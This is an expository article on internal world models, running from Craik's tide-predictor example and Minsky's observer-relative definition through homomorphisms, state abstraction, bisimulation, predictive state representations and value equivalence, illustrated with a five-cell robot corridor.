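# Internal world models: how an agent can predict a system without interacting with it

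## What it means for one system to be a model of another

An internal world model is a structure inside an agent that the agent can use to predict how its surroundings would respond to an action before acting. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. The idea has a long history in psychology, control engineering and artificial intelligence, and it rests on the ability to answer a question about an experiment without performing it. For example, an engineer can work out that a planned bridge will carry a train before anyone builds it.

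The engineer's answer came from a second system, in the engineer's head or on paper, that stood in for the bridge. This second system is a model, and the bridge is its target system.

### Craik's three steps

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik broke this kind of reasoning into three steps. In translation, now usually called encoding, the reasoner turns an external process into words, numbers or other symbols. In inference, the reasoner derives further symbols from those. In retranslation, now usually called decoding, the reasoner turns the new symbols back into an external process, as builders do when they follow a finished design, or at least recognises that events match them, as when a prediction comes true. An engineer who reasons this way about a bridge's strength learns much the same thing as by building the bridge haphazardly and measuring it, although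 the engineer works only with symbols.

Craik did not think this ability peculiar to minds. His main example of a machine that has it was the tide predictor, an analogue computer of wheels and pulleys that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the early 1870s. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, explains how it worked. The height of the tide at a port is very nearly a sum of simple oscillations, each with its own period:

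h(t) = Σ hᵢ cos(ωᵢt − gᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the speed of the i-th oscillation, which astronomers know from the motions of the sun and moon, while hᵢ and gᵢ are its amplitude and delay at that port. At Liverpool the largest oscillation comes from the moon and has an amplitude of 3.13 metres and a period of 12 hours 25 minutes. The sun causes another with an amplitude of 1.01 metres and a period of 12 hours. When the two are in step, they raise the water 4.14 metres above its mean level, but when they are opposed, they raise it only 2.12 metres, which is why tides grow and shrink over a fortnight.

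In the machine, each oscillation has a crank that turns at a speed proportional to ωᵢ and moves a pulley up and down. A metal band, fixed at one end, runs around all the pulleys, so its free end moves in proportion to the sum of their movements. A pen at that end draws the tide curve on a turning cylinder of paper. An operator carries out Craik's steps by setting the wheels to the amplitudes and phases for the port, running the machine, and reading the times and heights of high and low water from the curve.

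Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He meant that the model works in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment. It doesn't have to look like the process. One of his examples, the tide predictor, is a rack of pulleys that does not resemble the sea. Models are useful because they are cheaper, faster and more convenient than the processes they imitate. Turning the handle of one of the first tide predictors for four hours gave up to a year of a harbour's tides, according to the Science Museum's catalogue entry *Kelvin's second tide predictor, 1873*. Craik's other example was the liner *Queen Mary*, whose designers tested a small hull in a tank. The liner resembles the small hull as much as the hull resembles the liner, so Craik thought the difference in cost and convenience was the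 only logical ground for calling the hull the model.

He then proposed that nervous systems do the same thing. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. He offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. The tide predictor has no setting for a sailor's actions because they don't alter the tide, but an agent's actions can change its surroundings, so its model needs an input for them.

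Craik also warned that any working model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from its target. The tide predictor broke down in at least two places. A gear wheel has a whole number of teeth, so the cranks could only approximate the true speeds, and operators usually had to set the machine afresh for each year. Arthur Doodson, who directed the work at Liverpool, put the total error of two of his machines at no more than 1.5 centimetres and one minute, but this was relative to a calculation from the same formula and constants, not to the actual tide. The formula also had limits. Doodson doubted that such machines could predict the tide in an estuary, however many oscillations they included.

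### Minsky's three-way relation

Craik's definition depends on which respects matter at the moment, and they have to matter to somebody. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, included this observer in the definition he gave in his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. Suppose an observer B has questions about some object A. A second object, A*, is then a model of A for B insofar as B can get answers to those questions by using A* instead. If A is the world, B gets answers from it by doing experiments. A* is a good model if the answers B gets from it agree, on the whole, with those B gets from A on the questions B cares about. Being a model is therefore a matter of degree, and a system may be a good model for one observer and useless to another.

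Minsky insisted that the relation has three terms. He argued that leaving out B and B's purposes leads to a circular definition or a dispute over "essential features". Suppose we call A* a model of A whenever it shares A's essential features. The sea has a height, a temperature, a colour and a salt content. A harbour master needs the height and a swimmer may care more about the temperature, and the sea's properties don't determine which of them is essential. If we define the essential features as the ones a model has to share, the definition is circular. We can avoid this by specifying the questions that B wants to use A* to answer.

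B has to encode a question about A as a setting of A* and decode the result into a statement about A, and some of the knowledge may lie in those conversions. Minsky made this point about people. When a man M answers questions about the world, we credit the answers to some mechanism W* inside him. Minsky did not expect any intelligent machine to divide cleanly into a W* that holds all the knowledge and general-purpose machinery that only encodes and decodes, since the encoding and decoding are likely to use knowledge too.

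At the Liverpool tide office, the knowledge needed to predict tides was split between the machine and the staff. As Woodworth describes it, the operator copied the settings from a card made for one port and one year. The amplitudes for the lunar oscillations changed slightly each year because of a correction that follows from the moon's orbit. Staff calculated this correction when they prepared the card, so the gears contained only part of what the office knew about the moon. Once the predictions were made, an assistant subtracted each day's times and heights from the next day's, and a more senior colleague checked the differences for irregularities, which required knowing how a run of tides should look.

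Suppose a clerk calculates tomorrow's high water in full and then turns a pointer on a dial to the answer. The dial is right every time, and an observer can use it to answer a question about the sea, but the clerk has all the knowledge. Minsky's definition allows this because it doesn't limit how much of the calculation the encoding may do. He was content with an intuitive notion of a model, but conceded that it was too crude to support a detailed technical theory, particularly once he had applied it to a person's model of himself. A stricter account also requires the model's internal states to change in agreement with the target's states.

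### What "without interacting" means

Answering a question without interacting with the target means having no contact with it while working out the answer. There has usually been a good deal of contact beforehand. For example, the constants hᵢ and gᵢ in the tide formula came from a tide gauge at the port whose tides were being predicted, not from the theory of gravitation. The Liverpool office normally used a year of hourly readings, about 8,640 numbers. According to Doodson, an experienced assistant needed ten six-hour working days to extract the constants for about 40 oscillations. The office could then set up a machine in about an hour and produce a year of high and low waters in a day or two, and could repeat this for later years without another reading from the gauge.

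*The tide predictions for D-Day* (Parker, 2011) describes how the Allies needed tide predictions for the 1944 Normandy landings, on beaches that the German army held. British teams in small boats and midget submarines took a few measurements by night, far fewer than a proper analysis requires. In October 1943 William Farquharson, the Admiralty's superintendent of tides, sent Doodson 11 pairs of constants for a place he identified only as "Position Z" and asked for hourly heights over four months. He admitted that he had inferred the constants from very little data. Because of wartime secrecy, Doodson had not been officially told where the place was when he ran the constants on his machines in Liverpool. Parker concludes that the predictions were quite accurate and that Farquharson's constants compare well with those from modern computer models of the Channel.

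The people who made the predictions had no contact with those beaches, but they relied on contact that others had made. They predicted the height of the water. Planners had also wanted to know about currents, which were much harder to measure and so to predict. At the beach code-named Utah, an unexpectedly strong tidal current carried the landing craft two kilometres from where they were meant to land. Planners could learn the depth of the water from the curve but little about its sideways flow, which is a practical example of Minsky's point about questions.

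An agent may also need contact with the target just before it makes a prediction. To predict what would happen if it walked forward, it has to know where it is, and it may have to look to find out. This observation sets the model's starting state, and the agent then works out the answer without further contact with the target.

### A robot in a corridor

From here on, the example is an invented robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can try to move left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The corridor has a wall at each end, so trying to move left from cell 1 or right from cell 5 changes nothing. Cells 1 and 5 each have a charging post.

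The number of the robot's cell is the state of this system. A state is a description of a system at one moment that, together with the actions taken, is enough to predict what follows. The cell number is enough here because the chances for the next cell depend only on the present cell and the chosen move. If a low battery made the wheels slip more often, the state would also have to include the battery's charge.

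The actions are "move left" and "move right". The transition function takes the current state and an action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. For the corridor, it fits in a small table.

| Present cell | After "move left" | After "move right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for certain | 2 (0.8) or 1 (0.2) |
| 2 | 1 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) | 3 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) |
| 3 | 2 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) | 4 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) |
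| 4 | 3 (0.8) or 4 (0.2) | 5 (0.8) or 4 (0.2) |
| 5 | 4 (0.8) or 5 (0.2) | 5 for certain |

In symbols, the table is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the state s and the action a. Anyone who has the table can answer questions about the corridor without running the robot. For example, suppose the robot starts in cell 2 and tries to move right four times. It finishes at the post in cell 5 if at least three of the four attempts succeed, which has probability 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or about 0.82. Estimating this probability by experiment would mean repeating the four commands from cell 2 many times, and after a hundred trials the estimate would still have a standard error of about four percentage points. The calculation takes a minute and causes no wear on the robot, but it is only as good as the figure of 0.8, which presumably came from driving the robot and counting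 how often its moves succeeded.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and its goal, if it has been given one. "Always move right" is a policy. So is "move right if the goal is the post in cell 5, and left if the goal is the post in cell 1". The definition refers to what the agent has observed rather than to the state because observations may not reveal the state. Suppose the robot's only sensor detects whether there is a charging post in its cell. Cells 1 and 5 then give the same reading, so the robot can't tell from one reading at a post which end it has reached. It can tell from a longer record: if the sensor found no post, the robot tried to move right, and the sensor now finds one, the robot is in cell 5.

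The policy "always move right" specifies an action in every cell without predicting where that action will lead. The transition function's table predicts where both actions will lead from every cell, but it doesn't specify which one to take.

### The term "world model"

For prediction without interaction, a world model is an agent's internal model of the environment in which it acts. Machine learning researchers now use the term much more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026)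 treats prediction as central and includes Genie, which generates controllable virtual worlds after training on unlabelled internet video. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) separates two uses of the term, one for internal representations of the environment and one for predictions that guide action.

A memory cell that holds the number 3 while the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor represents the present state, but by itself it cannot be used to predict what a move would do. A video generator that continues footage of the corridor might show a robot rolling along convincingly, but if it cannot take commands to the robot as input, its footage cannot show how the result of "move left" would differ from that of "move right". *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise does not count a system as a world model merely because it generates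 plausible future video. A video generator that does accept actions, and whose pictures change with them as the real corridor would, is a world model in the sense used from here on. The table above is also a world model once the robot carries it and can use it.

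## How the model's states and sequences must correspond to the system's

The clerk's hand-set dial gives the right answer about tomorrow's tide, but unlike the tide predictor, it can't move on to the next tide unless the clerk resets it. If an operator sets the predictor's cranks for noon and turns the handle through one hour of tide, the cranks end up very nearly in the positions for one o'clock. The stricter account of modelling requires the model's state to correspond to the system's in this way at every step.

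### The condition for a single step

Let s be a state of the target, a an action, and T(s, a) the state that follows. The model has its own transition function, T*. Two further functions connect the systems: h(s) is the model state that encodes s, and g(s, a) is the model action that encodes taking action a in state s. The model steps forward in agreement with the target if, for every s and a,

h(T(s, a)) = T*(h(s), g(s, a))

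We can let the system take its step and encode the result, or we can encode the starting state and the action and let the model take the step. Both must give the same model state. A mapping that meets this condition is a homomorphism.

The function h may map several target states to one model state, which is called abstraction. If h and the recoding of actions are both one-to-one, the two systems differ only in their labels, and the mapping is an isomorphism.

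### From one step to many

The condition covers single steps, but agreement on whole sequences follows from it by induction. Suppose the target starts in s₀ and takes the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. Start the model in m₀ = h(s₀) and give it the recoded action g(sₖ, aₖ) at each step k. The claim is that mₖ = h(sₖ) at every step. It is true at step 0 because we chose m₀ that way. If it is true at step k, then

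mₖ₊₁ = T*(h(sₖ), g(sₖ, aₖ)) = h(T(sₖ, aₖ)) = h(sₖ₊₁)

The first equality follows from the claim at step k, and the second follows from the condition. The claim therefore holds at step k + 1 and, by induction, at every later step.

The corridor has five cells and two commands, so there are ten pairs of state and action to check. Checking these ten pairs covers all 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible sequences of twenty commands from each cell. The argument holds only if the equality is exact, and small mismatches can grow over many steps.

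### Folding the corridor

Suppose for now that every attempted move in the corridor succeeds unless a wall blocks it. The model can fold the corridor about cell 3 by recording only the robot's distance from the middle. Cell 3 becomes distance 0, cells 2 and 4 become distance 1, and cells 1 and 5 become distance 2.

The original commands don't work in this smaller model. "Move right" takes the robot from cell 2 to the middle but from cell 4 to the end, so "move right" has no single result at distance 1. Recoding the commands as "inward" and "outward" removes the conflict. Moving right is inward in cell 2 and outward in cell 4, while in cell 3 both commands are outward. The condition now holds for all ten pairs. For example, moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, which is encoded as distance 0, and moving inward from distance 1 also gives distance 0.

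The fold still works when each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, because that probability is the same in both directions. This table gives the folded model's transition function.

| Distance from the middle | After "inward" | After "outward" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not available | 1 (0.8) or 0 (0.2) |
| 1 | 0 (0.8) or 1 (0.2) | 2 (0.8) or 1 (0.2) |
| 2 | 1 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) | 2 for certain |

The charging posts are at distance 2, so we can use the folded table to calculate how long the robot takes to reach the nearest one. Each successful move takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the robot needs an average of 1.25 attempts from distance 1 and 2.5 from the middle. From the middle, it arrives within three attempts with probability 0.896. The five-cell table gives the same figures. However, we can't use the folded table to predict which post the robot will reach, because folding discarded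 the side it is on.

Folding also restricts how we can describe the actions. Suppose moves always succeed and the robot starts at distance 1 with the commands "right, right". It ends at distance 1 if it began in cell 2 and at distance 2 if it began in cell 4. The recoding g depends on the real cell, so a user of the folded model has to describe the actions as inward and outward from the start. Recording the side as well would fix this, but side and distance together identify the cell, so the model would have five states again.

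### A grouping that fails

Now suppose the model merges cells 1 and 2 into a single state called "left", keeps the other three cells as they are, and moves still always succeed. "Move right" takes the robot from cell 2 to cell 3, which is outside "left", but from cell 1 only to cell 2, which is still inside it. So the model would need two different results for the same action in the same state.

We can make the equation hold for every pair, even with the merge, by calling the move right "stay" when the robot is in cell 1 and "leave" when it is in cell 2. But the model then has a "leave" action in the state "left", and a robot in cell 1 cannot perform it. Naming every action after its result would make the equation hold for any grouping, but g would then have to work out each result, much as the clerk did. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, the computer scientists Ravindran and Barto rule out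 the merge by requiring that every action available in a model state has a counterpart in every target state that maps to it. The folded corridor meets this requirement.

With the 0.8 restored, a robot that could detect only the block would find that the block and its action are not enough to predict what follows. If it has just entered "left" from cell 3, it must be in cell 2, and trying to move right will take it out of the block with probability 0.8. If it first tries once to move left, it is probably in cell 1, and the chance that a move right then takes it out drops to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. So "left" isn't a state in the sense defined earlier. In general, as David Abel notes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), merging states leaves an agent with a partially observable process, in which the block is only an observation.

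### The version for probabilities

When outcomes are uncertain, the condition applies to total probabilities. Take any two pairs of state and action that the model treats as one. They must have the same total probability of leading into each block of merged states. In symbols, for every block B,

Σ p(s′ | s, a) = p*(B | h(s), g(s, a)), summing over all s′ in B

Only the total probability of reaching each block of states has to match. From cell 3, moving left leads to cell 2 with probability 0.8 and never to cell 4, while moving right leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8 and never to cell 2. Both actions have a total probability of 0.8 of reaching the block made of cells 2 and 4, so both can count as "outward".

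The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave this condition for Markov chains, which are systems that move by chance from state to state, with no actions to choose. They called a chain lumpable if a grouping of its states satisfies the condition. Fixing a policy turns the corridor into a Markov chain, and whether a grouping works can depend on the policy. Under "always move outward", the chain is lumpable into the three distances. Under "always move right", it isn't, because cells 2 and 4 then lead to different distances. The merge of cells 1 and 2, which failed earlier, works under "always move left" because neither cell then leads out of the block. That grouping could be used to predict a robot that always moves left, but not to decide whether the robot should move left.

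An agent choosing between actions therefore needs the condition to hold for each action. Thomas Dean and Robert Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), called a grouping homogeneous when, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each other block. Their algorithm takes any initial grouping and finds its coarsest homogeneous refinement. In the corridor, we can start with two blocks, the cells with posts (1 and 5) and those without (2, 3 and 4). "Move right" leads to a post from cell 4 but not from cells 2 or 3, so we have to separate cell 4. "Move left" separates cell 2 from cell 3 in the same way. We then have to separate cells 1 and 5 too, because a move right can lead to cell 2 from cell 1 but not from cell 5, and this leaves us with the original five cells.

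This method misses the fold because it compares "move right" only with "move right". Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's framework to include symmetries. Their standard example is a square grid with a goal, symmetric about a diagonal. If A and B are mirror-image cells, going east from A is equivalent to going north from B, because both moves bring the agent one step closer to the goal and end in equivalent cells. Ravindran and Barto point out that this grid cannot be reduced at all without recoding the actions, which allows the two halves to be folded together.

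They also required state-action pairs that the model merges to have the same expected reward. A reward is a number that measures how good it is to take a given action in a given state. Cells 1 and 5 can share a state if both posts work, but not if only the post in cell 5 works, even though the robot moves the same way in both cases.

When both conditions hold, an agent can solve the smaller problem and convert the solution back, which Ravindran and Barto call lifting. Lifting "outward" in cell 2 gives "move left". In cell 3, two commands correspond to "outward", and their rule gives each a probability of one half, though any other split would also work. They proved that an optimal policy for the reduced model remains optimal after lifting. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), a 2022 result showed that any policy for the reduced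 model, optimal or not, has the same expected total reward as its lifted version has in the full problem. An agent can therefore use the smaller model to compare suboptimal policies as well as to find the best one.

### Ashby's observers

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, set out the idea for deterministic machines in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), before it was used for decision problems. He described it in terms of observers who differ in how many states they can tell apart.

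One of Ashby's machines has five states, with a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b and e → e. Suppose an observer can't distinguish a from d, or b from e. If we call these pairs K and M, and rename c as L, this observer sees K → M, L → K and M → M, so the machine is still predictable. Another observer distinguishes only P (a, b or c) from Q (d or e). For this observer, P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes to P, since a goes to e while b and c stay inside P. Ashby expected such an observer to blame the measurements and look for finer ones. He argued that a simplified account of a system can be partial and still complete in itself. For example, whether the product of two numbers is odd or even depends only on whether each number is odd or even, so four facts cover every case.

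Few groupings have this property. For a four-state machine with a → b, b → b, c → d and d → c, Ashby listed the six groupings, out of fifteen possible, that leave a predictable machine. One merges a with b and c with d. Another merges b, c and d and keeps a apart. Neither simplifies the other, so the six can't be ranked in a single line from detailed to crude. They form a lattice, with the full machine at the top and a one-state machine at the bottom. The one-state machine always satisfies the condition, but an observer learns from it only that the system persists. Ashby placed the reduction of a whole economy to "boom" and "slump" near the bottom of such a lattice. A homomorphism therefore guarantees that a model is consistent with its target, but the model may still be useless.

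Ashby also noticed that a working model usually has details of its own that don't matter. A tin mouse can be a satisfactory model of a living mouse if we ignore the tin in one and the protein in the other. A simplified version of the model then matches a simplified version of the target. Ashby took this relation to be symmetric, as Craik did with the liner and the hull, and judged a model better the less each side had to be simplified before the two matched.

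### Rosen's modelling relation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a similar diagram central to his book *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), which concerns systems that act on predictions. The diagram has a natural system on one side and a formal system, such as a set of equations, on the other. Arrow 1 is the causal process that moves the natural system from one state to the next. Arrows 2, 3 and 4 correspond to Craik's encoding, inference and decoding, and lead through the formal system to a prediction about the natural one.

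*The modeling relation*, which presents Rosen's account, gives the test as 1 = 2 + 3 + 4, where "+" means "followed by". If following arrows 2, 3 and 4 in order gives the same result as following arrow 1, the diagram commutes and the formal system is a model.

Unlike Rosen's diagram, the homomorphism condition has no arrow from the model back to the target. This matters whenever h merges states, because a model state then decodes to a set of possible target states. In the folded corridor, distance 2 decodes to "cell 1 or cell 5", so Rosen's diagram commutes if the observer measures the distance but not if the observer measures the cell. The homomorphism condition is also stricter in that the model must agree with the target at every step, whereas a single prediction can be right however the inference reached it.

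*The modeling relation* stresses that neither system determines the encoding and decoding, so someone has to devise them from outside. A companion piece, *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?*, adds that deciding whether the diagram commutes is a "very subjective enterprise". The decision isn't subjective for the invented corridor, because we stipulated both transition functions and can check the ten pairs. For a real harbour, nobody has written down the sea's transition function, and the Liverpool staff could only compare predicted tides with some of the tides that came. Someone has to judge how close the match must be, but once they have set a tolerance in centimetres, they can measure whether a given prediction falls within it.

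### Rules that usually hold

Exact agreement is rare outside invented examples. One response is to keep a simple rule that is mostly right and add exceptions where it fails. In *Induction* (1986), the computer scientist John Holland, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Richard Nisbett, and the philosopher Paul Thagard built a theory of learning on rules of this kind. Shalizi's review, *The Best-Laid Schemes o' Mice an' Men*, describes each rule as having the form "if there is a message with this property, post that message". Several rules may apply at once and contradict one another. A rule with a stricter condition overrides a more general one, which gives a "default hierarchy" of rules and exceptions. Each rule also has a strength based on its past success, and stronger rules are more likely to act.

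If the corridor had a thousand cells, its full transition table would cover two thousand pairs of cell and command. Two default rules would cover nearly all of them: a move right raises the cell number by one with probability 0.8, and a move left lowers it by one with the same probability. Each wall would need one exception. Without these exceptions, the rules would still be right about 1,998 of the 2,000 pairs.

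Exceptions can repair a bad merge in the same way. Suppose the default for the block "left" is that a move right leads out of it with probability 0.8. This is wrong in cell 1, but cell 1 has a charging post that the robot's sensor can detect. The exception "if there is a post, a move right stays in the block" corrects the predictions about leaving the block. It does this by restoring the distinction between cells 1 and 2 that the merge had removed, but only for the one command that needs it.

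Patching a rule with exceptions can keep it in use even when a different set of rules would be simpler and more accurate. Shalizi gives the example of physics students, who arrive with rules about moving bodies that work well enough in daily life. When a lesson contradicts one of these rules, they tend to keep it and add an exception for the classroom. An entrenched rule may not even predict well. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found that experienced clinicians trusted responses to inkblot cards that seemed to fit a diagnosis but had no real connection with it, while overlooking less obvious responses that had a slight one. A default may therefore have survived for a long time because of its exceptions, so its survival is weak evidence that it matches the target.

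### States that are nearly alike

A second response is to merge states that behave almost alike and work out how much harm this does. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) notes that exact homomorphisms are fragile because a change in the transition probabilities or rewards can break them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a five-state corridor much like the robot's, except that an outward move from either end leads back to the middle. Left and right moves have separate chances of success. The corridor folds exactly if these chances are equal, but any difference between them prevents an exact fold.

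Ravindran and Barto deal with this by making the reduced model's transition probabilities and rewards weighted averages over the state-action pairs that it merges. One of their examples is a navigation task with four nearly identical quadrants, in which some regions are open in certain quadrants and blocked in others. In the averaged model, a move into one such region succeeds with probability one half, and a move into another with probability three quarters. In the real environment, each of these moves either always works or never does, so the averaging adds randomness that the environment doesn't have. The weights can also reflect how often the agent meets each case while it learns, so the averages may become outdated if the agent's behavior changes.

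They also derived a limit on the loss. An agent finds the best policy in the averaged model, lifts it and follows it in the real environment. Let γ, a number below 1, be the discount factor, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now. Then, from any starting state, the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (Kᵣ + (γ / (1 − γ)) × δ × Kₚ / 2)

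Here Kᵣ is the largest error in the averaged rewards, δ is the difference between the model's highest and lowest rewards, and Kₚ is the largest total error in the probabilities of moving into the blocks.

Suppose the robot's moves right succeed with probability 0.9 and its moves left with probability 0.8. The folded model uses the average, 0.85. Each attempt that begins at a post earns a reward of 1, every other attempt earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The rewards match exactly, so Kᵣ = 0, while δ = 1. The averaged probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.05, so Kₚ = 0.1. The formula gives a maximum loss of 9, while the robot can earn at most 10.

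The actual loss is far smaller. The best policy in the folded model is to move outward, and in cell 3 its lifted version picks left or right at random. The best policy in the real corridor picks right, where the wheels work better. From cell 3, the robot's expected return is about 7.82 with the lifted policy and 7.92 with the best one, a loss of about 0.10. From the other cells it loses nothing. The limit is larger because it has to cover the worst environment with the same three error figures, and this corridor is a mild one. Ravindran and Barto concede that their definition allows an approximate homomorphism from any decision process to any other, and that the limit is then too loose to be useful. Philosophers raise a related objection to exact correspondences. As Artiga observes in *Understanding Structural Representations*, such correspondences are easy to find between things that represent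 nothing.

The limit applies to a grouping that somebody has already chosen. To choose one, it helps to have a measure of how different two states are. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes the bisimulation metric, a distance between states that depends on how the environment behaves and not on how the states look. In a common form, the distance between states s and t is the smallest d that satisfies

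d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) )

The first term is the difference between the rewards for action a. W is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the outcomes of a in s into its outcomes in t, where d itself measures the distance between outcomes. Two states are therefore close if they earn similar rewards now and lead to states that are close to each other. If, from both states, every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, but the rewards differ by 0.2, the distance is 0.2.

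The distance d(s, t) is zero exactly when the rewards match and the two states can share a block in a homogeneous grouping. Otherwise it limits the error from treating them as equally good, because the best achievable totals from s and t differ by at most d(s, t). In the corridor, cells 1 and 5 give the robot's sensor the same reading. If only the post in cell 5 works, the distance between the two cells is still at least 1, because an attempt that begins in cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and one that begins in cell 1 earns nothing.

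## How the question decides what the model must contain

What a model may leave out depends on the task as well as the target, as the corridor's charging posts showed. An agent that only has to choose good actions can often leave out more than the homomorphism condition allows.

### What merged states have to share

In 2006 the computer scientists Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ranked five rules for merging states by how much each one preserves. Most of the rules use action values. An action's value in a given state, under a given policy, is the total reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then following the policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what happens when an agent uses the merged states for planning or learning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem like the corridor.) In planning,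 the agent works out a policy from the merged transition function and rewards, while in learning it estimates action values from experience.

| Merged states must have the same | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, and chances of reaching each block, for every action | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| value for every action under every policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
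| value for every action under the best policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| best action, with the same value | finds a best policy | estimates may never settle, but the choices they imply are best |
| best action | can fail | can settle on a worse policy |

Each rule allows every merge that the rule above it allows, and often more. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, plus a colour and a counter that each take d values. The agent can raise the counter for a penalty of 1, or raise the colour for a penalty of one more than the colour's current number, and neither helps it reach the goal. The counter affects no reward, so the agent can drop it and still have the value of every action. The agent must keep the colour under the third rule, because the colour determines the penalty for raising it.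 It can drop the colour under the fourth rule, which requires only the value of the best action, and the number of states then no longer grows with d.

The fifth rule reduces the grid to the X coordinate alone, and planning with that gives a worse policy. To see how this can happen in the corridor, suppose only the post in cell 5 works, and each attempt that begins there earns a reward of 1. "Move right" is the best action in all five cells, so the fifth rule merges them into one state. Both commands lead from this state back to itself and earn the same average reward. An agent that plans with the merged model therefore has no reason to prefer right to left, although the merged state is enough to record the best action once it has been found.

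All five rules require exact matches, but *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate versions. The looser of the five rules also tie the model more closely to its task. Walsh and colleagues wanted to carry an abstraction from old tasks to new ones, so their method keeps any variable that mattered in at least one old task. They warn that these variables may not suffice if the agent has seen few tasks or the new one is unusual.

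### States made of predictions

These rules start from an existing list of states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) instead builds the state from the answers to questions, called tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "move left, then detect a post". Its answer, called a prediction, is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions, given the history so far. In cell 1 this test is certain to succeed, because the wall keeps the robot at the post. In cell 5 it succeeds only if the move fails, which has probability 0.2. The test therefore distinguishes two cells where the robot's sensor gives the same reading.

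A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which the agent can calculate the prediction for every other test. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates each entry by

P(t | h, a, o) = P(aot | h) / P(ao | h)

Here h is the history before the action, t is a test on the list, and aot is the test made of a, then o, then t. Both terms on the right are predictions for tests, so the agent can get them from the list it already has.

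Littman and colleagues' example is a row of five positions, much like the corridor. "Float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already there, and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling in this way towards 0.2.

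No record of the last k actions and observations is enough to predict this system exactly, because the agent may have floated more than k times since the last reset. But two predictions are enough, one for "reset and see 1" and one for "float, see 0, reset and see 1". The first is 0.5 after either one float or two, but the second is 0.5 after one float and 0.375 after two, so the pair distinguishes these cases. An agent can predict the system forever from these two numbers without representing any of the five positions.

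Updating this pair requires a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues proved their main result for lists in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the entries. Such a list never needs more tests than there are hidden states in the smallest ordinary model, and for the float and reset system their construction gives five tests. They left open how an agent could learn the tests from experience, and *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, later introduced the first algorithm for it.

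### Models that only have to get the values right

A predictive state representation has to answer every test. An agent that plans to collect reward may need far fewer answers. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones by looking at how such an agent uses its model. It starts with a function v that guesses how much reward will follow from each state, and improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

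new v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

In a Bellman update of a value function v, the policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Repeating this update brings v to the true value of the policy. Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if the update gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets.

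Value-equivalent models can predict different movements for the agent. Suppose both posts in the corridor work, moves always succeed, and γ is 0.9. The best achievable totals are 10 in cells 1 and 5, 9 in cells 2 and 4, and 8.1 in cell 3. Now take a model that is correct except that it swaps the two moves from cell 3, so "move right" leads to cell 2 and "move left" to cell 4. With these totals, the update at cell 3 gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for both moves, in the swapped model and in the real corridor. The swapped model is therefore value equivalent to the corridor for this value function and every policy, and planning with it does not reduce the robot's total.

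Then the post in cell 1 breaks, and the robot learns of the new rewards but keeps its model. In the crossed model, the best route from cell 3 to cell 5 begins with "move left". The robot moves left and reaches cell 2, where the model's best action is "move right", which takes it back to cell 3. It keeps moving between the two cells and never charges.

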